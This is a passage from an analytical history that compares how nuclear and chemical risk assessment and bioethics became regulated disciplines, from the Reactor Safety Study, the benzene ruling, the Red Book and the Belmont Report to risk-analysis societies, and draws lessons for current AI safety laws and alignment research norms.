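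Few people read past the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study. The summary compared the risks of 100 reactors with those of fires, air crashes and hurricanes, and put the chance of the reactors killing 1,000 people at about the same as that of a meteorite doing so. Its graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out cancers that would appear decades later. Wellock traces the comparisons to James Ramey, a commissioner at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) who saw their value for public relations. The AEC's general manager had hoped the study would "bury" the one from 1957.

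### From disgrace to standard practice

Critics attacked the study so fiercely that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC in 1975, appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its error margins were "greatly understated". The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and nobody could follow a calculation from start to finish, which made proper peer review almost impossible. The reviewers also doubted that fires added as little to the risk as the study claimed. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had damaged more than 1,600 cables in March 1975, including 628 important to safety.

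Yet the reviewers thought the method itself was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever establish with much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience had already shown. The group partly met this objection by advising against relying on absolute probabilities without adequate data, but it thought the trees could still show which failures mattered most. It also complained that the NRC had not adjusted its priorities to the study's findings on small leaks and human error.

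In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study. Two months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open, causing a small leak of cooling water. Because of a misleading control panel, the operators thought the valve had closed. They mistakenly shut off pumps the reactor needed, and part of the core melted.

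The accident restored the method's reputation, although the study had not predicted it exactly. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) notes that Rasmussen's team had analysed a different reactor design and had not listed this sequence of failures. A single accident could not confirm a frequency of 1 in 20,000, but it did confirm the study's ranking of dangers. Wellock and Bartel both wrote their histories while working for the NRC, which now depends on the method. However, the 1978 review supports them on this point, because it singled out small leaks and human error before the accident.

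The NRC then made the method routine. According to an article in Resources, a magazine from the think tank Resources for the Future, two NRC handbooks from 1981 and 1983 standardised much of it. In 1995, twenty years after the original study, the commission adopted a general policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more widely, alongside its older engineering rules.

### The benzene ruling

Nuclear regulators chose to adopt risk assessment, but the courts forced it on regulators of workplace chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and it set each limit as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Good studies linked benzene to leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about exposures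 near 10 parts per million, and its policy did not require any.

In July 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four justices that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", so before setting a limit OSHA must find that a workplace poses a significant risk which the limit would reduce. Three of the four added that OSHA had to show this was more likely than not. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on a separate ground, that Congress had delegated too much of its lawmaking power. Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three others, found no significant-risk requirement in the Act.

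Stevens said the test was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and allowed OSHA to lean towards caution when the evidence was uncertain, but he used odds to explain "significant". A one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not qualify, whereas a reasonable person might well act on a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. Knowing that a chemical caused cancer was not enough to place its risk between those two figures, so OSHA began to calculate the risk. In 1987 it issued the same limit of 1 part per million, and estimated that exposure over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at 10 parts per million, against about 10 at the new limit.

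The ruling applied to one agency under one statute, and the EPA was already estimating cancer risks. It had wider importance because OSHA had expected industry to prove that an exposure was safe, and the Court moved the burden of proof to the regulator. Missing data now favoured the companies, since workers continued to be exposed to benzene at the old limit until OSHA could make its case. The decision created work for risk analysts, but a contemporary law review comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called it a major setback for OSHA.

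### The Red Book

By then each agency calculated risk in its own way, and companies were disputing the science behind decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde and asbestos. Congress ordered a study, and the 14-member committee that wrote it included university scientists, a chemical company's employee, a car workers' union official and Paul Slovic. Industry groups wanted a central panel of scientists to take over risk assessment from the regulators. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, rejected that proposal. It concluded that the basic problem was incomplete data, which moving the work to another office would not fix.

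The committee instead divided risk assessment into four steps:

1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause the harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of harm change with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: how many people receive which doses?
4. Risk characterisation: how much harm follows, and how uncertain is the estimate?

Risk management comes after risk assessment, when officials also weigh the law, costs and public opinion. Separating the two was meant to stop officials from adjusting the science to suit a decision they had already made. Warner North, a member of the committee, wrote in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that this scheme was perhaps the most widely reproduced part of the report.

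The division is not clean because, as the committee recognised, the scientific stage also involves value judgments. The committee identified about 50 points at which the evidence is insufficient and an analyst has to assume something. It recommended that agencies write down in advance the default assumptions they would use unless good data supported different ones. Common defaults are that a chemical which causes cancer in animals can do so in people, and that risk is proportional to dose, so only a zero dose carries no risk. Agencies chose such defaults partly because they would rather overestimate a danger than miss one.

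An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on it. A chemical's unit risk is the extra lifetime chance of cancer from breathing one microgram per cubic metre of air throughout life. The EPA publishes such figures through a programme called IRIS. Suppose the unit risk is 5 in a million and people breathe 2 micrograms per cubic metre:

2 × 5/1,000,000 = 1/100,000

In a city of a million people, that means ten extra cancers over a lifetime. But suppose the unit risk comes from a study of people exposed to 1,000 micrograms, of whom 0.5 percent developed cancer because of it. Nobody has measured the risk at 2 micrograms. The default assumption draws a straight line from the study result down to zero, and other curves pass through the same result:

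| Assumption about low doses | Lifetime risk at 2 micrograms | Extra cancers per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is proportional to dose (the default) | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Risk is proportional to the square of the dose | 1 in 50 million | 0.02 |
| No risk below 10 micrograms | None | 0 |
| Risk is proportional to the square root of the dose | About 1 in 4,500 | About 220 |

The EPA often treats lifetime risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 as a grey area, and acts more readily above it. This chemical's risk falls in the grey area under the default assumption and above it under the square root, while the other two assumptions would give the agency little reason to act. Measuring the air more precisely would not show which curve is true. Fixing the default in advance does not show this either, but it makes an agency's decisions consistent and lets critics see what they are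 arguing about.

### AI laws without an agreed method

Three laws now require frontier developers to assess severe risks from their models. The table gives their main terms as of December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
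| Core duty | Publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a similar framework | Evaluate the model, then assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Who chooses the method | The developer | The developer | The provider, usually under a code of practice |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
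| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

All three laws require risk assessments, although no one has agreed on how to make them. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how to calculate that risk or what level is too high. Each developer describes its own thresholds, so a court can more easily punish a company for breaking its framework than for writing a weak one. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created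 an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires yearly audits from 2028.

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, much as Rasmussen's team did. It requires companies to evaluate general-purpose AI models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No such standard existed when this requirement took effect, so the Act lets companies rely on a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code must estimate probability and severity, but they may do so in words instead of numbers, and they propose their own levels of acceptable risk.

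Legal requirements also came before the methods for meeting them in the 1970s. The AEC had to account for accidents in 1970 and 1971, before it had hired Rasmussen, and the benzene ruling came three years before the Red Book. In both cases legal pressure helped produce the method, so the lack of one is a poor argument against the AI laws, though it is a reason to expect the early assessments to be bad. Most published tests of dangerous capabilities correspond to the Red Book's first step. They can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but they provide much less evidence about how often people would use it for one and how much damage would follow.

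Public agencies paid for the early reactor and chemical assessments and published them, so Lewis's group could criticize the *Reactor Safety Study* in detail. AI developers write their own assessments, and SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets and security details. NASA's history shows why outside scrutiny matters. According to Resources, the agency began to develop numerical safety goals in 1969 but did not adopt them, and it abandoned probabilistic risk assessment partly because its first estimates of catastrophic failure were high enough to threaten the whole space programme if they became public. This came out only after the Challenger accident in 1986.

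A dispute like the one over benzene may arise in Europe. The Commission can order a company to reduce a model's risks, and fine it for not complying, if an official evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how probable a disaster must be for concern to count as substantiated. The first developer to contest such an order will probably argue, as the oil industry did in 1980, that the regulator has shown a hazard but not a significant risk.

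## What did common principles and methods settle?

As laws made ethics review and risk assessment compulsory, much of the work went to people outside bioethics and risk analysis, such as biologists on review boards and lawyers at regulatory agencies. They needed guidance short enough to apply. Bioethicists gave them a list of principles. Two reviewers could accept all of the principles and still disagree about a case. Risk analysts gave them procedures but could not agree on what "risk" means.

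### From principles to a consent form

Congress asked the National Commission to identify the principles behind ethical research. The commission worked them out at a four-day meeting in February 1976 and in monthly sessions over almost four years. The government published the result in 1979 as *The Belmont Report*, which sets out three principles, each with a practical requirement.

| Principle | Meaning | Requirement |
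|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide for themselves, and protect those who can't | Get informed consent |
| Beneficence | Do no harm, and make the benefits as large and the harms as small as possible | Weigh the study's risks against its benefits |
| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Choose subjects for scientific reasons, and not because they are poor or easy to reach |

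The principle of respect for persons leads to a consent form in a few steps. If people are entitled to decide what happens to them, they must have information about the study, understand it and be free to refuse. The Belmont Report also considered how much information was enough. Doctors usually told patients what other doctors told theirs, but that custom was no guide to an experiment nobody had tried. The report suggested a "reasonable volunteer" standard, under which researchers disclose whatever a person would want to know before taking part in something they did not need for their own care. A researcher can turn that standard into a list of purposes, risks, alternatives and the right to withdraw. A board can check the list much more easily than it can check whether volunteers understood it.

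A principle sometimes supports two opposite rules. Respect for persons implies that prisoners should be free to volunteer for research, but also that they should be protected from pressure to take part, because people in prison may agree to things they would refuse outside. The commissioners called this a dilemma. A 1978 regulation settled it in practice by allowing only a few kinds of research on prisoners.

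The commissioners had often agreed before they had any principles. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the commission, recalled in "The Tyranny of Principles" (1981) that members usually agreed on which research was acceptable but disagreed about why. If he was right, the principles mostly gave them a common way to justify decisions they could already reach.

Tom Beauchamp also worked for the commission, while he and James Childress were writing the textbook that later dominated the teaching of medical ethics. Their approach, known as principlism, uses four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. Beauchamp (1994) explains in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* that none of the four is absolute. Each is a firm obligation that can give way only to another obligation, and somebody has to judge which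 matters more in each case.

The four principles are also too abstract to apply directly, so Beauchamp relies on "specification", which means adding detail to a principle until it becomes a usable rule. His example is a doctor who runs a clinical trial and owes knowledge to future patients and the best care to present ones. One possible rule forbids doctors to use their own patients as research subjects. Another allows it if they tell the patients about both roles and any conflict of interest. Beauchamp treats both as legitimate specifications. He proposes choosing between them by how well each fits with the other principles and with moral judgments people already hold with confidence, but two hospitals could apply that test honestly and end up with different rules.

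### Why officials liked principles

The sociologist John Evans argues in *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism* (2000), and again in *A Critical History of Bioethics* (2022), that principlism spread because officials could administer it. In the 1960s, scientists and theologians were arguing about goals, such as whether people should try to perfect the human species. When Congress took an interest, the state became their audience, and government employees can more easily defend a policy by citing values everybody supposedly shares than by citing their own view of human destiny. A short list of principles also makes a decision look like a calculation that outsiders can check, which is part of the appeal of cost-benefit analysis. Albert Jonsen, who sat on the commission, wrote that policy makers had needed a "clear and simple" ethical basis for regulating research, and that the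 principles supplied it.

Evans adds that doctors gave up little by accepting the list. They already believed in helping patients and not harming them, they adapted to autonomy, and justice has rarely mattered much. But the argument about goals disappeared. For example, a critic might object that a trial of cochlear implants will teach society to think less of deaf people. A review board cannot consider that objection unless the critic can restate it as a harm to an individual subject, and in that form it is weak.

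Beauchamp defended principlism six years before Evans's first article, but his defence answers part of Evans's charge. He argues that the principles come from a "common morality" that all reasonable people share, and that no list or text has final authority over what the principles require. He also holds that weighing and specifying principles takes judgment throughout, so he never promised a calculation. In 2021, *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, by Childress and Beauchamp, defended the same position against new critics.

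The two sides are partly answering different questions. Principlism could have spread because it suited officials and still be a sound way to think about ethics. The wording of the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human research, suggests that Evans is right about officials but blames the principles too much. Under the rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, such as its effects on public policy. The Belmont commissioners had written that beneficence obliges society to consider the long-term risks of new knowledge, but the regulators took those effects out. An AI review board that copied this rule would have to ignore most of what worries alignment researchers.

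Britain is a problem for one part of Evans's explanation. He attributes the appeal of fixed principles partly to Americans' distrust of officials who use their own judgment, yet he describes principlism as dominant in Britain, where people have trusted officials more. Principlism may have succeeded there because the textbook had an early start, or simply because the British imitated the Americans.

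Evans has also moved closer to the defenders. In *Response to Callahan and Winslade* (2014) he called principlism "the best of the bad options" for hospitals, research review and government commissions, provided the principles are ones the public holds. He thinks research into Americans' values would find several that the current four principles omit, including concern for the common good. He still objects that nobody can use the current four to reject a technology outright.

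### Thirteen definitions of risk

Risk analysts tried to begin with definitions. In 1985 the Society for Risk Analysis asked a committee under Lawrence Gratt, a consultant, to agree on the field's main terms. Gratt (1989) recalled in *The Definition of Risk and Associated Terminology for Risk Analysis* that the members expected the common terms to be easy. Deisler and Schwing, in the history they wrote for the society, report that the committee grew from eight members to fourteen and at one point was considering 13 possible definitions of "risk". By mid-1986 the members had given up on defining "risk analysis". By March 1987 they had also failed to agree on "hazard", "risk", "risk assessment" and "risk characterisation", even though the National Research Council's Red Book had defined several of these terms four years earlier. They then set out to explain why people used the words differently,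 and their last recorded meeting was in 1988.

According to the textbook chapter *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the prominent risk analyst Stan Kaplan told the Society's 1996 annual meeting that the committee had worked for four years. He said it concluded that each author should define risk in their own way, as long as they explained it clearly. He also said this happened when the Society was "brand new", so he may have merged Gratt's committee with a brief earlier attempt that also failed.

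Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people, and another has a 1 in a million chance of one that kills 10,000. The expected loss at each is 0.01 deaths a year, so an analyst who defines risk as expected loss must call them equally risky. An analyst who defines risk as a list of possible accidents, each with its own probability and consequences, can call the second plant worse. A third analyst might point out that the first probability comes from decades of accident records and the second from a few experts' guesses, and count the weaker evidence as part of the risk.

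The practice of risk analysis spread anyway, largely because few people had to make this comparison. The nuclear regulator needed the frequency of core melts, and the environmental agency needed cancers per million people. Each could write its own handbook because nobody had to add the two results together. Agencies, unlike a committee of volunteers, also had legal deadlines. Deisler and Schwing note that people adopted some common definitions through everyday work, without formal agreement, and that a few of these came to be used for more than one kind of risk.

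The Society tried again in 2014 with a committee under Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, and this time accepted more than one definition. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) states that a single set of definitions "is not realistic". It lists seven definitions of risk, among them "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", and separately lists ways to measure it. All three analysts in the example would find their measure in the second list. Separating definitions from measures lets people who accept the same general idea of risk argue openly about whether expected deaths is a good measure of it. The committee itself holds that expected losses can be informative about large populations and about the risk to an individual, but not otherwise.

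Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2018) wrote a companion document for teachers, *Core Subjects of Risk Analysis*, which set out what a two-year master's degree should cover, from probability and fault trees to risk communication and law. They wanted the field to have a core like that of statistics, where people can't call themselves statisticians without knowing certain things. But they left open what to teach on disputed topics, including how best to define risk. A third document, *Risk Analysis: Fundamental Principles* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2018), was more prescriptive. It advised analysts to accompany every probability with a judgment of how strong the knowledge behind it is.

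It is hard to find evidence that these documents changed what agencies do. The Society can recommend a vocabulary but cannot enforce one. In the same document on principles, Aven and colleagues call the state of the field's foundations "chaotic" and concede that risk analysis is not widely recognised as a science of its own. The Society's announcement, *The Emerging Science of Risk Analysis* (2018), still called the field "emerging" 38 years after the Society's founding.

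### One standard for every agency

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, did have power over agencies. In January 2006 it proposed a bulletin that would have imposed one set of technical standards on almost all federal risk assessments. John Graham, who ran the OMB's regulatory office, had been president of the Society for Risk Analysis ten years earlier. The OMB asked the National Research Council to review the draft, and John Ahearne, who chaired the review committee, was also a former president of the Society.

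In January 2007, Ahearne's committee published *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin from the Office of Management and Budget*, which called the bulletin "fundamentally flawed" and advised the OMB to withdraw it. One problem was that the bulletin defined risk assessment as a kind of document, so broadly that the definition covered a study of a single hazard and conflicted with the Red Book. The bulletin also contained little about engineering, where analysts study how structures and machines fail. The committee thought the OMB should set general goals and leave each agency to write technical guidance for its own subject. Later that year the OMB dropped the bulletin and, with the White House science office, issued a memorandum that mostly restated general principles from 1995.

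The committee also criticised how the bulletin handled the "central" estimates of risk it called for in important assessments. For the illustrative chemical in the discussion of the Red Book, four assumptions about low doses gave 0, 0.02, 10 and about 220 extra cancers per million people. Their average is about 58 and their median about 5, but neither number matches what any of the four assumptions predicts. An official who required a central estimate would be asking analysts for a single number that hides a disagreement about biology.

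The experts in this dispute all accepted risk assessment, and they were arguing partly about policy. A central estimate is usually lower than the cautious one that health agencies prefer, so a uniform rule would probably have weakened some regulations. Agreeing on a method did not settle how cautious to be, even among past presidents of the same society.

The National Research Council twice revised the approach set out in its Red Book. The Red Book's four steps end with risk characterisation, a summary that scientists hand to the people who decide. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), another committee argued that this is too late to find out what the decision is about. For example, neighbours of a proposed incinerator may care most about children's asthma, and a careful estimate of cancer deaths won't help them. The committee wanted officials and affected people to help frame the questions at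 the start and keep discussing them throughout the analysis. The National Academies' *Glossary* for such work counts people as affected even if they are unaware of the possible harm, so an agency can't rely on complaints to identify them.

*Science and Decisions* (2009) addressed assessments that took years, sometimes decades. It advised the Environmental Protection Agency to begin by listing the options for reducing a risk, and then to do only as much analysis as it needed to choose among them. It also pointed out that when an agency has no data on a chemical, it often leaves the chemical out of the calculation, which has the same effect as assuming the chemical is harmless. Both committees kept the four steps and changed what happens before and around them.

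### AI ethics borrows from medicine

Companies, governments and charities published dozens of ethical codes for AI in the late 2010s. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). Many of the codes resembled medical ethics. AI4People, an influential European group, adopted Beauchamp and Childress's four principles and added "explicability", which requires that people be able to understand how an AI system works and who is responsible for it.

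Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that these groups had copied medicine's principles without the conditions that make them work. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users. Medicine also has long traditions about what a good doctor does, as well as review boards and past cases that help people apply principles to decisions. Doctors who violate these standards can lose their licence or be held liable in court. Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on principles for AI might hide deep political disagreements about what those principles mean.

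Later writers mostly accepted these differences but thought principles could still do some good. In *Ethics as a Service* (2021), Jessica Morley and colleagues proposed that an independent board help set a company's code and audit it, while the company's staff apply it to each product. In *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), Elizabeth Seger conceded that broad principles are a poor starting point for design rules, but thought their main value was their slow influence on developers' work culture. That is plausible but hard to test, because a company can adopt the language of principles without changing anything else.

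Mittelstadt's comparison is probably too favourable to medicine. American doctors had shared aims and an old professional code throughout the Tuskegee study, and outside reviewers gained power over research only when federal funding depended on their review. This suggests that accountability is the most important of the four things he found missing in AI. AI has gained some accountability since 2019, because frontier developers now face fines under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. But these laws apply to companies, and individual alignment researchers still have no professional licence that could be revoked.

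### What counts as AI safety?

Alignment researchers usually describe their work as part of AI safety, but people disagree about what that term covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three definitions. The broadest includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The second applies mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems, which leaves work on biased algorithms and privacy at the edge of the field. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes research that doesn't use engineers' methods, such as Nick Bostrom's philosophical arguments about advanced AI or proposals to license large training runs.

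Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad definition because they think it better explains what existing research has in common and would do more to reduce harm. It still excludes research that isn't about harm, such as some work on whether people who use AI to govern others have a legitimate claim to that power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms to work together more, and want governments to consult both.

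The definition affects who gets heard. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It is less certain whether a broader label would reduce harm. Such a label might bring neglected researchers into policy discussions, but might also spread a limited budget across problems that need different skills. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for their view on philosophical grounds and do not measure either effect.

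The failure of Gratt's committee suggests that alignment researchers can develop useful methods without first settling this argument. But they will need narrower definitions wherever a result has consequences. Under SB 53, for example, a developer has to know whether a risk counts as catastrophic, and it could not determine that from a general definition of safety.

### A code for alignment research

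The closest thing to a Belmont Report for alignment is a code, proposed in July 2026, for how researchers should support their claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that ordinary AI research rewards good average performance, while alignment researchers must show that rare and terrible failures will not happen. Its eight principles include openness, independent verification and a running record of what researchers do not know.

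The code has more detailed rules than most AI principles, and they get stricter as the stakes rise. Someone with an early idea need only label it as conjecture, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A researcher whose claim will help justify releasing a model must meet all eight principles, and independent verification means that an outside team tries to break or reproduce the result. Researchers may withhold dangerous details, but a committee with at least one outside expert must record the reason and how long the details will be withheld. For the most important claims, Navaie wants a standing body modelled on the institutional review board.

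Navaie tested the need for such a code on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie was also the only scorer. A separate exercise scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. A second person scored three of them and mostly agreed with the first scorer. This suggests that others can apply the scale, but it does not show that high-scoring papers are more reliable.

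Navaie writes that independent verification scored "near zero" in every group of papers, but the published averages for three of the four groups are between 0.75 and 1. Full reporting of results and structured records of uncertainty did score zero in every group. The eighth principle in the code is "epistemic hygiene", which means keeping speculation apart from fact, but the scoring guide replaces it with "decision relevance", which means telling officials what a result implies.

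Navaie calls the code a proposal and has not yet tested it with a working laboratory, journal or funder. A company that adopted it alone would pay for hostile checks that its competitors avoid, so Navaie wants conferences, regulators and funders to require it. Funders could set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. For Coefficient Giving, which expected to spend $1 billion in 2026, that would be $50 million to $100 million.

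## Did journals, societies and degrees make these fields disciplines?

In 1973 Daniel Callahan, the co-founder of the Hastings Center, wrote in "Bioethics as a Discipline" that bioethics was not yet a full discipline. Most of its practitioners had come from other fields and were more or less inventing it as they went along, without agreed standards for good work or for teaching. He saw some advantage in this, because the field did not yet have old traditions and dominant figures to constrain it.

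Callahan recalled that he and some colleagues had spent months persuading a group of doctors that medical training did not qualify them to make moral decisions. One day the doctors brought in a harrowing case and demanded a quick yes or no. Callahan mumbled that he wasn't really qualified to tell them what to do, and they asked who was.

Callahan gave bioethicists three tasks, which were to identify which problems in medicine and biology raise moral questions, provide a systematic way to think about them, and help doctors and scientists decide correctly. He considered the third by far the hardest. It required a method designed for medicine, because one taken unchanged from philosophy or theology would miss the legal, political and psychological sides of a case. The method also had to give a reasonably clear answer by the time a doctor needed it, for instance when a patient's life depended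 on a decision at four o'clock the next day. Callahan wanted bioethicists to learn some sociology, psychology, history and science as well as philosophy, and admitted that the list was impossible.

Callahan wrote that an important test of bioethics' acceptance would be how far doctors and scientists called on it. Members of an academic discipline normally judge each other's work, but this test gave a say to the people whose decisions bioethicists were supposed to question. Callahan saw the difficulty, since he expected doctors to misunderstand the real nature of their problems in almost every case. But he expected philosophers to be wrong just as often, and hoped that constant argument over actual patients would correct both.

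Schütz (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity*, interprets the title of Callahan's essay as a tactic. Callahan associated academic disciplines with "arrogance, insulation, neurosis, and narrowness", and he later said that bioethics wasn't one. But "discipline" was a familiar word, and it made a mixed group of people look like something doctors could recognise and use. The Library of Congress took the title literally, citing Callahan when it added "bioethics" to its catalogue in 1974.

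### Bioethics gets its journals and its society

Callahan's essay appeared in the first issue of *Hastings Center Studies*, a journal for long, reflective articles. The Center already published the *Hastings Center Report*, which it then regarded as a newsletter. *Studies* closed in 1974 after two volumes, while the *Report* has lasted more than fifty years. This reflected a change in the field that Callahan later regretted, as bioethicists moved from asking what new biology would do to society towards questions such as how to improve a consent form. He told an interviewer in 2000 that the broader work had been harder to fund and harder to keep people interested in.

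Paid posts in bioethics existed before there was any standard for filling them. According to the National Academies, American medical schools began appointing philosophers and theologians to teach medical ethics in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and these teachers gradually produced a scholarly literature. The Hastings Center tried to avoid the habits of a profession. It held small meetings, many in its founders' homes, and invited people to bring their families.

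No single society covered the field until 1998, when the Society for Health and Human Values, the Society for Bioethics Consultation and the American Association of Bioethics merged to form the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities. The three had served, roughly, teachers of the humanities in medical schools, people who advised hospitals on cases, and academic bioethicists. The merger gave them one annual meeting, though bioethics and the humanities remained separate subjects in the new society's name.

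By about 2000 bioethics had its own degrees, departments, journals and societies, as The Wilson Quarterly's *The Transformation of Bioethics* recounts, and doctors could call in a bioethics consultant to help with a dying patient. It had clearly passed Callahan's test, but it is less clear that it had its own way of judging work. Callahan came to call it an "oligopoly of fields" dominated by philosophy, medicine and law, with theology and history pushed out. Even philosophers disagreed about how much of it belonged to them. *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* contrasts two British philosophers, John Harris, who treated the field as a specialist area of applied moral philosophy, and Mary Warnock, who resisted the idea that philosophical expertise should determine public policy. Journals and societies gave people from these fields somewhere to meet, but a lawyer and a philosopher could still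 judge the same article by different standards.

### A society founded to own a journal

Risk analysts founded a society because they wanted a journal. Robert Cumming, a biologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had noticed that people who studied risk had trouble publishing. Journals on cancer or genetic mutation preferred papers that stayed within their subject, and many risk studies came out only as reports that libraries did not hold. In early 1979 Cumming lectured at 11 laboratories in five European countries and discussed the problem with Lars Ehrenberg, a biochemical geneticist in Stockholm. Each then asked 40 or 50 scientists whether they wanted a journal, and nearly all did.

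The steering group first met at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington on October 1, 1979, according to Deisler and Schwing. The 11 people present took the need for a journal for granted and discussed who should own it. They worried that researchers would lose control of the journal if it belonged to a publisher, so most favoured creating a society. Its constitution began as a marked-up copy of the Society of Toxicology's. The Society for Risk Analysis was incorporated on August 28, 1980. It sent out its first newsletter in March 1981 and the first issue of *Risk Analysis* that spring. By June it had 443 paying members, and Cumming was its president and the editor of both publications.

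The journal solved the publishing problem, but it didn't give its readers a shared identity. In 1985 the society's incoming treasurer, Michael Gough, said that few members, if any, would describe themselves as risk assessors. They still called themselves biologists, engineers or lawyers. That year the society also set up the committee on definitions, which never agreed on what "risk" meant.

### The argument over a PhD

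At the society's 1991 annual meeting, a panel debated whether universities should offer a PhD in risk analysis. Tony Cox, a consultant, was in favour, arguing that a field already existed but had grown up mostly outside universities. Lester Lave of Carnegie Mellon University replied that the main purpose of a PhD was to fill academic posts in the basic sciences. Several other academics wanted risk analysts to be well grounded in an established discipline but still able to earn a doctorate in risk analysis. John Graham, who chaired the panel and had founded the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, doubted that universities were organised to support the mix of subjects a separate department would need. Someone in the audience recalled that people had once argued the same way about systems engineering, and predicted that this debate would fade in 10 or 20 years.

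Lave had pointed out that a new PhD programme needs professors and that universities had few posts in risk analysis for its graduates, so somebody had to pay for the first posts. In 1998 the society asked the government for money. Its president, Yacov Haimes, sent a proposal for university centres to the White House, every member of the Cabinet, congressional leaders and the main agencies that used risk analysis. By the third quarter of the year, the society had sent more than 200 letters and received about two dozen friendly replies, but no commitment of funding. The education committee then started a newsletter column listing the courses that already existed.

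Agencies probably saw little need for the centres. The law required them to assess risks, but they could hire a toxicologist or an engineer and teach the method on the job. Medical schools needed someone to teach their students ethics, and most of their staff had no training in the subject. Bioethicists could therefore find work within universities, while demand for risk analysts came mostly from outside them.

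Members were still asking for recognition years later. The Society for Risk Analysis' *RISK newsletter* (2007) reported on an informal survey that 26 people filled in at the 2006 annual meeting. Among other things, they wanted wider acceptance of risk as a discipline, useful educational programmes in risk analysis, and standard best practices. The sample is tiny and came from one session, but the answers fit the society's own description of the field as "emerging" in 2018. The prediction that the argument would end within 20 years was too optimistic.

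Alignment researchers could avoid this obstacle, since a donor the size of Coefficient Giving can endow posts without waiting for a government. But endowed posts would not settle Lave's objection, because universities would still have to decide whether a graduate in alignment knew something that a good computer scientist did not.

### Should a learned society take sides?

The Society for Risk Analysis avoided controversy from the start. Its founders had registered it in the same tax category as a trade association because that was quicker, so it was legally free to lobby. But in the mid-1980s its council refused a request to testify in a lawsuit on the science alone, because it thought even neutral testimony would look like support for one side. The society also declined to comment on the Delaney Clause, the law that banned food additives found to cause cancer in animals.

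Some members thought silence made the society irrelevant. Bernard Goldstein, who received its main award in 1999, warned that if risk analysts did not speak for science, other people would, and risk analysts would probably dislike what those people said. John Ahearne pointed out that other learned societies had taken positions, though not easily. Supporters of taking positions also hoped that doing so would attract members.

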